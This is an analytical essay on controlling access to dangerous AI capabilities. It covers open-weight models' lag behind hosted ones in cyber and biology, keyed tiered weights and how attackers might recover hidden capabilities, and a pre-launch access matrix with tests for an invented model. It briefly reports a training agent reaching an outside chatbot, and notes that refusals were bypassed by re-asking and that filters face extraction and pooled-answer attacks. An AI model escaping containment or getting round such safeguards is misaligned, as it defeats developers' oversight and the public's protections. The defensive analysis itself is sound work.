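In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that rivals would match its Mythos models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It also warned that the rivals might release such models without safeguards against misuse.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as the best hosted models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a model almost seven months older.

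Other measurements give similar figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, released in August, six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a wider gap on those that keep their questions private, possibly because developers train their models on material that resembles the public tests.

| Measurement | What it covers | Gap |
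|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 models | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, private tests | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, public tests | 4–6 months |

By Epoch AI's measure, GLM-5.3 had matched the best hosted models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

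Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

### What attackers are using

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because of automated hacking tools, originally designed for red teams, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Better identity checks could make resold accounts harder to get, but they can't affect open models. In its statement, the NCSC didn't say how many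 attackers used open models and how many used resellers.

The attacks didn't depend on new flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured systems among the weaknesses that attackers exploited. This supports Uren's argument about everyday crime, because an attacker who can get in with a default password doesn't need Mythos 5. It is weaker evidence about attacks that require finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software, where the best model may still give an attacker a large advantage.

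### Open tools in biology

In biology, the open alternatives include specialised design tools as well as general models. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience surveyed these tools for a Global Risk Index. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how the researchers narrowed them down:

1. They searched the literature and asked experts, which produced 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and viral vector design.
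2. They shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities.
3. They selected 57 leading tools with a variety of tasks and designs.
4. They scored each of the 57 on its potential for misuse, its maturity and its availability.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", the highest level of concern, and another 15 "Amber". Several Red tools have worrying functions, such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Over 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight of the 13, are open source.

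These percentages describe the 57 selected tools, not all 1,131. Availability was also part of the assessment, so some tools may have been rated Red partly because they were open. A Red rating doesn't mean a tool can produce a weapon by itself. RAND's Steph Guerra said "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Guerra was more worried about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about drug companies' tools, which are mostly proprietary.

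Nobody can withdraw tools that are already openly available, and no single government could control new ones, because the study's 57 finalists came from developers in 24 countries. But most of them had appeared in the 18 months before the study. If the field keeps changing this fast, access rules for future tools could soon cover many of the most capable ones.

Limits on hosted general models may also remain useful. Many biological tools are hard for beginners to use, and Zakaria warns that connecting them to a general model that can plan and reason could make them easier. If hosted models refuse to help unverified users run these tools, the tools would stay hard for beginners to use, at least until an open general model can give the same help.

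### Does a delay help defenders?

A restriction can be worthwhile even if it only lasts a few months. AISI describes the gap between hosted and open models as preparation time for defenders. In that time they have to find a flaw, confirm it, tell the software's maintainers, write a fix, release it and get users to install it. If all this took five months, a six-month lead would leave a month to spare, but a four-month lead would give attackers a month to exploit the flaw.

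Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, is the best example of what defenders can do with early access. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it got access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. That is about 14 times its earlier monthly rate. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argued that defenders finally had a chance to win "decisively".

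But a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working exploits. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The open model didn't have to match Mythos at finding flaws, because the fixes had already revealed them. Some people are also slow to install updates, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect them.

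Most organisations have made less progress than Mozilla. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found serious flaws much faster than anyone released patches. Many organisations also have older problems that a better bug-finding model won't solve. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes energy systems never meant to be connected to the internet, and quotes a security executive frustrated that default passwords are still an issue.

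The NCSC advises organisations to list every system that outsiders can reach, close off those that only staff need, strengthen logins and watch for automated attacks. Organisations could have started on most of this years ago without any restricted model. A few extra months will help only those that use the time, and rushing is also risky. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* suggests that rushed updates by companies and agencies caused a series of outages in November, which affected banks and US air traffic control.

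A slow access programme also uses up the time it is meant to give defenders. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April, but most security teams couldn't apply for a Mythos model until October. If open models take six or seven months to catch up, a team admitted in October had almost none of that time left.

Z.ai tried a much shorter delay. It gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks might be enough for a software company to fix a few urgent flaws, but probably not for a hospital to install the updates.

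Open models are also available to defenders, including defenders who fail a developer's vetting. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a ransomware crew can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the critic on speed, but it doesn't show that small firms would be safer without open models.

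### Can published weights carry tiers?

So far, publishing a model's weights has meant giving everyone the same capabilities. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative they call a tiered language model. The developer publishes one set of weights, and anyone can run the public configuration. A user with a secret key can rearrange about 5% of the parameters to form a model with additional capabilities.

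The key is a list of swaps. One entry might exchange a neuron in layer 3 with a neuron in layer 9. Others exchange attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate each word to earlier ones. With *N* positions and *k* swaps, the number of possible keys is:

```
N! / ((N − 2k)! · 2^k · k!)
```

Six positions and two swaps allow only 45 keys. But a key for the smaller of the two models tested had 878 neuron swaps, so an attacker couldn't try every possible key.

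The developer has to plan for the key from the start. When the researchers applied random swaps to 5% of Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary open model, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They therefore train a tiered model in two stages:

1. **Both configurations learn from public data.** Only the keyed configuration can update the movable 5% of the parameters, while both update the rest. The public configuration therefore learns to rely on the other 95%.
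2. **The keyed configuration learns from private data.** Training now changes only the movable parameters. A penalty applies whenever the public configuration's predictions drift from what they were before this stage.

The models had 180 million and 650 million parameters, too few to test dangerous capabilities directly, so the researchers used harmless substitutes:

| Private capability | With the key | Without the key |
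|---|---|---|
| Predicting Spanish text | Improves steadily | Doesn't improve |
| Following instructions | Wins over 85% of comparisons | Wins about 15% |
| Recalling 400 invented biographies | Recalls all of them | Recalls none |

The method can require as little as about 5% more training. It also worked with three tiers, in which each higher key unlocked another language. This arrangement would suit an institute like Haddad's because she could run the virology tier on the institute's own computers without sending confidential data to the developer.

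### What an attacker could recover

Anyone who downloads a tiered model also downloads the restricted knowledge, though they can't yet use it. El Feghali and colleagues tested three ways to access it.

First, they retrained the public configuration on half of the biographies. It learned those but could recall nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. A model that had never seen any of the biographies did just as well.

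This is good evidence that the key can hide facts, but weaker evidence that it can hide skills. Practice with some exploits can teach a model to write others, whereas learning one invented person's salary doesn't help it infer another's. An attacker with enough examples could try to teach the public configuration that skill directly, as with any open model, without the key. The researchers didn't test whether the hidden parameters would make this easier.

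In the next test, which gave the attacker part of the key, recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of it. However, the test measured only correct answers. A more sensitive measure, such as the model's loss, might reveal correct swaps to an attacker before the answers improve.

Finally, the researchers looked for the movable parameters by size. Training had left many of them smaller than their neighbours, and a simple search found roughly half. The search couldn't determine which parameters to swap with each other, but it narrowed the problem. They acknowledge that they have no mathematical proof of security and that a well-resourced attacker could try stronger methods.

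A leaked key may be the most likely failure, because all users in a tier share one key, as in SudoLM. The developer could change the key for future models but couldn't lock the copies people already had.

### Deleting the module before publication

A developer could instead train a model with GRAM, delete the virology module and publish only the core. Specialists would use the complete model on the developer's servers.

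| | Tiered language model | Published core without the module |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted knowledge in the public file | All of it, rearranged | Only what leaked into the core |
| Effect of retraining | Didn't reveal hidden facts; untested for skills | Recovers some capability, and more with more data |
| Effect of a leak | A leaked key unlocks every copy | A leaked module works with every copy of the core |
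| How specialists get access | A small key, used on their own machines | A hosted service |
| Largest model tested | 650 million parameters | 5 billion parameters |

El Feghali and colleagues object that holding back parameters undermines the purpose of open release, partly because outside researchers can't study what is missing. They also note that a key is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than an adapter with a similar effect, and so easier to distribute. These are good reasons to use keys for licensed or confidential data, where a leak would do significant but limited harm.

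For dangerous capabilities, deleting the relevant module from the released model is safer than locking it behind a key. A key can't unlock knowledge that isn't in the file, and the developer keeps control of the module unless someone steals it. To restore the capability, an attacker would have to find suitable data and retrain the released core, which takes more effort than copying a key from a website.

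Either method protects only the models of developers who choose to use it. If another company publishes an equally capable model with nothing removed, attackers can download that one.

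## How can an access design be specified and tested before launch?

A developer can check whether its access rules work before outsiders start using the model. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all described such checks.

### What three developers require before release

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat access restriction as two steps. The developer first writes a policy on who may use the model and for what, then configures the controls that enforce it. Either step can fail even if the other is done well. For example, a policy might sensibly reserve exploit writing for red teams, while a mistake in the gateway's settings makes it available to everyone.

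Shah and colleagues would also have the developer make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. One kind argues that the model can't do the harmful task at all. The other is for models that can, and relies on stress tests in which people try to get past the safeguards. Shah and colleagues concede that these tests measure how hard a capability is to reach, and that nobody yet knows how to estimate overall risk from that. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration, because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

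OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each new stage. The research stage mostly concerns containing the model, so controls on people matter more from the second stage on. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that staff get the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse as the public. Staff use can therefore test those classifiers before launch, though few employees are likely to have the virology expertise to test the biological ones thoroughly. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

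OpenAI bases its decision to deploy a model on two documents, according to its April 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and a Safeguards Report assesses the protections. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy. These rules may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

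Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The passage gives no figure for that standard, so outsiders can't tell how far short the classifiers fell.

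Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and on how the developer tests them. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major developers already test before release, but that failing the tests may have no consequences, and asks who decides whether a risk report is good enough. For now, the companies largely decide this themselves. Before testing begins, a developer can at least write down the pass marks and name the person who can stop the launch, which makes a bad result harder to excuse.

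### An access matrix for an invented launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch Heron, a hosted model that is good at general office work, cybersecurity and biology. Heron and all the figures about it are invented to illustrate the method, and the figures are not recommended values.

The developer first tests Heron without safeguards and finds that it can write working exploits and help design viral proteins. It can't argue that the model is harmless in either field, so it needs restrictions and evidence that they hold. It defines five roles:

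- A public user has an account and nothing more.
- A verified individual has also proved their identity.
- A red team member, such as Brandt, works for an approved testing firm.
- A biology researcher, such as Haddad, works at an approved institute.
- A customer administrator adds and removes colleagues.

The gateway keeps two kinds of log. A basic log records the account, the time and the classifiers' labels. A full log also stores the prompt and the answer for 30 days.

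All five roles may use Heron for general work:

| Role | Evidence | Logging | Custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public user | Email address | Basic | Developer's accounts manager |
| Verified individual | Email address | Basic | Developer's accounts manager |
| Red team member | Firm's login | Basic | Firm's administrator |
| Biology researcher | Institute's login | Basic | Institute's administrator |
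| Customer administrator | Employer's login and a hardware key | Basic, plus every change to a colleague's role | Company officer who signed the contract |

The rules for cybersecurity differ more between roles:

| Role | Permitted work | Evidence | Logging | Custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public user | Debugging and installing updates | Email address | Basic; full for refusals | Developer's cyber manager |
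| Verified individual | Also malware analysis and finding flaws in their own code | Photo ID, hardware key and a description of the work | Full | Developer's cyber manager |
| Red team member | Also exploits and simulated attacks on agreed targets | Photo ID, hardware key, the firm's record of testing and the client's authorisation | Full, with the target's name | Head of the firm's red team, and the developer's cyber manager |
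| Biology researcher | Same as a public user | Institute's login | Basic; full for refusals | Developer's cyber manager |
| Customer administrator | Same as a public user | Employer's login and a hardware key | Basic; full for refusals | Developer's cyber manager |

In biology, only one role gets more than the public:

| Role | Permitted work | Evidence | Logging | Custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
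| Public user | Textbook biology | Email address | Basic; full for refusals | Developer's biology manager |
| Verified individual | Textbook biology | Email address | Basic; full for refusals | Developer's biology manager |
| Red team member | Textbook biology | Firm's login | Basic; full for refusals | Developer's biology manager |
| Biology researcher | Also virology, toxicology and molecular design for a stated project | Photo ID, hardware key and the institute's approval of the project | Full | Head of the laboratory, and the developer's biology manager |
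| Customer administrator | Textbook biology | Employer's login and a hardware key | Basic; full for refusals | Developer's biology manager |

Users who verify a photo ID get access to some cyber work but no extra biology, because many people defend their own software alone, whereas most advanced virology takes place at an institution that can vouch for the project. This rule will shut out a competent biologist who works independently on a computer, and the developer should record that as a known drawback.

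The administrator can give Haddad access to virology but can't use that access herself or change her own role. In Brandt's six-person firm, the administrator probably tests networks too, so the firm's owner would have to approve the administrator's red team role. The job titles in the last column are placeholders, and each needs a named person and a named deputy before launch.

People can hold more than one role, and five roles allow 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations. Few developers would test them all. Heron's developer lets an administrator also be a red team member or a biology researcher and forbids every other combination. That leaves seven cases to test, which are the five single roles and two pairs.

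The developer can then check the settings automatically. For each of the ten cyber and biology cells, it writes 25 requests that the policy plainly allows and 25 that it plainly forbids, or 500 in all. Because no request is borderline, a wrong result probably means the gateway is misconfigured. The developer can repeat the check whenever a setting changes.

### Six tests with pass marks

The settings check uses honest, simple requests. The remaining tests cover people who try to get around the rules, people whose work the rules might obstruct, and the staff who have to respond.

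| Test | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|
| Recovering a withheld capability | In 1,000 hours, attackers with public accounts get useful answers to at most 1% of restricted requests |
| Held-out questions | A public account scores at most 5 percentage points above guessing, after allowing for the margin of error |
| Pooled answers | Pairs of public users complete at most 2 more restricted tasks in 100 than pairs using an open model |
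| Approved work | In every role, at least 95% of permitted jobs finish without a wrongful block |
| Revoking an account | The last answer ends within one minute of the order and one hour of the first report |
| Contractors and resellers | Custodians find all ten planted accounts within 24 hours |

A real attacker may try much harder to recover a withheld capability than a team hired to test the safeguards. To compensate, Shah and colleagues suggest telling the team exactly how the safeguards work, or loosening them during the test. They also suggest keeping the team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

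A test should produce a rate that the developer can compare between versions. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports how often automated attackers could extract the hidden reasoning behind a model's earlier answers. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. A person might still find a technique that the automated attackers missed.

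Attackers may also train another model on Heron's answers. OpenAI warns that a model trained on harmless coding answers may learn skills that are also useful for attacks. Heron's developer could test for this by training a small model on answers the policy allows and checking whether it gets better at writing exploits. If the developer plans to sell fine-tuning, the attack team should also try retraining Heron itself.

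The developer sets aside a held-out set of questions before building the filter and reads the results only once, as Vanagas and colleagues did. If Heron fails on its held-out set and the developer uses the results to repair the filter, that set is no longer a fair test, so the developer needs several sets before it starts.

The target is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options. Vanagas and colleagues gave no credit for pushing a score below that, because a model has to recognise the right answer to avoid it consistently. They also excluded any field in which the full model didn't beat guessing by at least five points, since every restriction would appear to work there.

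Suppose Heron scores 27% on 400 biology questions through a public account, with each refusal counted as a guess. The 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 32%, so Heron fails because the upper end is above the 30% limit. With the same score on 1,600 questions, the interval narrows to about 25% to 29% and Heron passes. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge better than skill, so the cyber version should include practical tasks on an isolated network.

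A pooled-answers test checks whether two users can combine their answers to do work that neither is allowed to do alone. For example, two people with public accounts could build an exploit by each asking half of the questions.

The developer should give the same tasks to pairs who have only an open model, because attackers can already use one. If the pairs with Heron complete 9 tasks in 100 and the others complete 8, Heron has added little. If the pairs with Heron complete 20, the developer needs monitoring that compares accounts.

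**Approved work.** The pass mark applies to each role, because an average can hide the people whom the filters hurt most, as it did for biologists when Fable 5 launched. It also applies to whole jobs. Suppose a penetration test takes 50 requests and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them at random:

```
jobs with at least one wrongful block  =  1 − 0.99^50   =  about 39%
if the filter wrongly blocks 0.1%      =  1 − 0.999^50  =  about 5%
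```

A filter that correctly allows 99% of harmless requests would therefore interrupt two jobs in five. In practice, blocks tend to cluster in sensitive jobs, so some users would be interrupted far more often than this and others almost never. The developer can measure this before launch by inviting 20 security testers and 20 biologists to do their normal work on Heron for two weeks.

**Revoking an account.** OpenAI's system for stopping research jobs cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞 explains that the delay occurs because the system briefly reuses stored permission checks instead of checking again. A customer gateway that stores permissions in the same way would have a similar delay.

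The human decision may be the slowest part of cutting off access. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's AI agents reached an outside chatbot during training. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Heron's developer should therefore run a timed exercise that starts when a custodian reports a stolen login, preferably at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The simulated thief should have a long answer in progress, a working software key and a second session open through a cloud reseller.

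The exercise should also include switching off the permission service. OpenAI's system stops the output of frontier models in research if the control system itself becomes unavailable. Heron's gateway should likewise refuse restricted requests when it can't check who is asking.

**Contractors and resellers.** A test that covers only customers would be hard to justify after the Mythos Preview incident, in which outsiders used a contractor's login. To test for this kind of misuse, the developer gives ten accounts access they shouldn't have and doesn't tell the custodians which ones. One might belong to an evaluator whose contract ended last month, and another to a reseller's customer whom nobody approved. The custodians have a day to find them by comparing recent users with the approved list.

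The developer should also send the 500 settings requests through every cloud platform that will sell Heron. If a platform can't apply the matrix, it can sell only the public version.

A failed test doesn't always have to delay the whole launch. If Heron wrongly blocks too many biologists, the developer can launch everything else and open the biology role later. But if public users can extract virology answers, closing the biology role won't help, because the public service runs the same model. The developer has to strengthen the filter or postpone the public launch.

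### How many reviewers does it need?

Heron's developer expects 3,000 applications a month for the restricted roles. A reviewer spends 20 minutes on each and has 120 hours a month for this work after training, meetings and leave:

```
3,000 × 20 minutes  =  1,000 hours
1,000 ÷ 120         =  8.3, so nine reviewers
```

Nine reviewers have 1,080 hours between them, which leaves 80 for appeals. At the refusal rate from the earlier calculation of applicant errors, the developer would refuse about 73 applicants a month, most of them honest. If all 73 appealed and each appeal took an hour, the team would have seven hours left.

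Twenty minutes is enough to read a form and check a public record, but probably not to reach a client or a biosafety officer. If 300 of the applications need two more hours each, the total rises to 1,673 hours and the developer needs 14 reviewers.

A rush at launch would be worse. If 9,000 people apply in the first month, and each application takes 20 minutes with no appeals, as in the simpler case, nine reviewers can handle 3,240 and leave 5,760 people waiting. After that, the team can process only 240 more applications a month than it receives, so clearing the queue takes another 24 months. Adding three reviewers from the second month would cut that to less than five months. The developer could also invite applicants in groups, which would spread out the work but deliberately make some defenders wait.

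Reviewers who are far behind may start approving applications after only a glance. The developer can check for this by mixing in a few fake applications each month, and can help prevent it by limiting how many cases one person decides in a day.

### What can wait until after launch?

| Settle before launch | Can wait |
|---|---|
| What the model learns in training, and whether to build in removable modules such as GRAM's | New roles, such as one for independent red team members |
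| Whether to publish the weights | Small adjustments to the filters |
| Terms on logging, suspension and resale | The full list of accepted certificates |
| A working way to revoke access on every route | Limits on the number of users per customer |
| Named custodians, deputies and someone who can stop the launch | Faster approval for customers with a good record |
| Pass marks and unread sets of held-out questions | Better software for reading foreign IDs, if a person can review failures meanwhile |

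The developer can postpone the items on the right only if it starts with the stricter option. For example, it can admit independent red team members in the third month, after studying how approved firms use Heron. If it admits them at launch and later revokes their access, they keep the exploits they have already received.

When access starts out strict, a temporary exclusion can easily become permanent once the launch team moves on to the next model. Each postponed decision therefore needs a review date and a named person responsible for making it.
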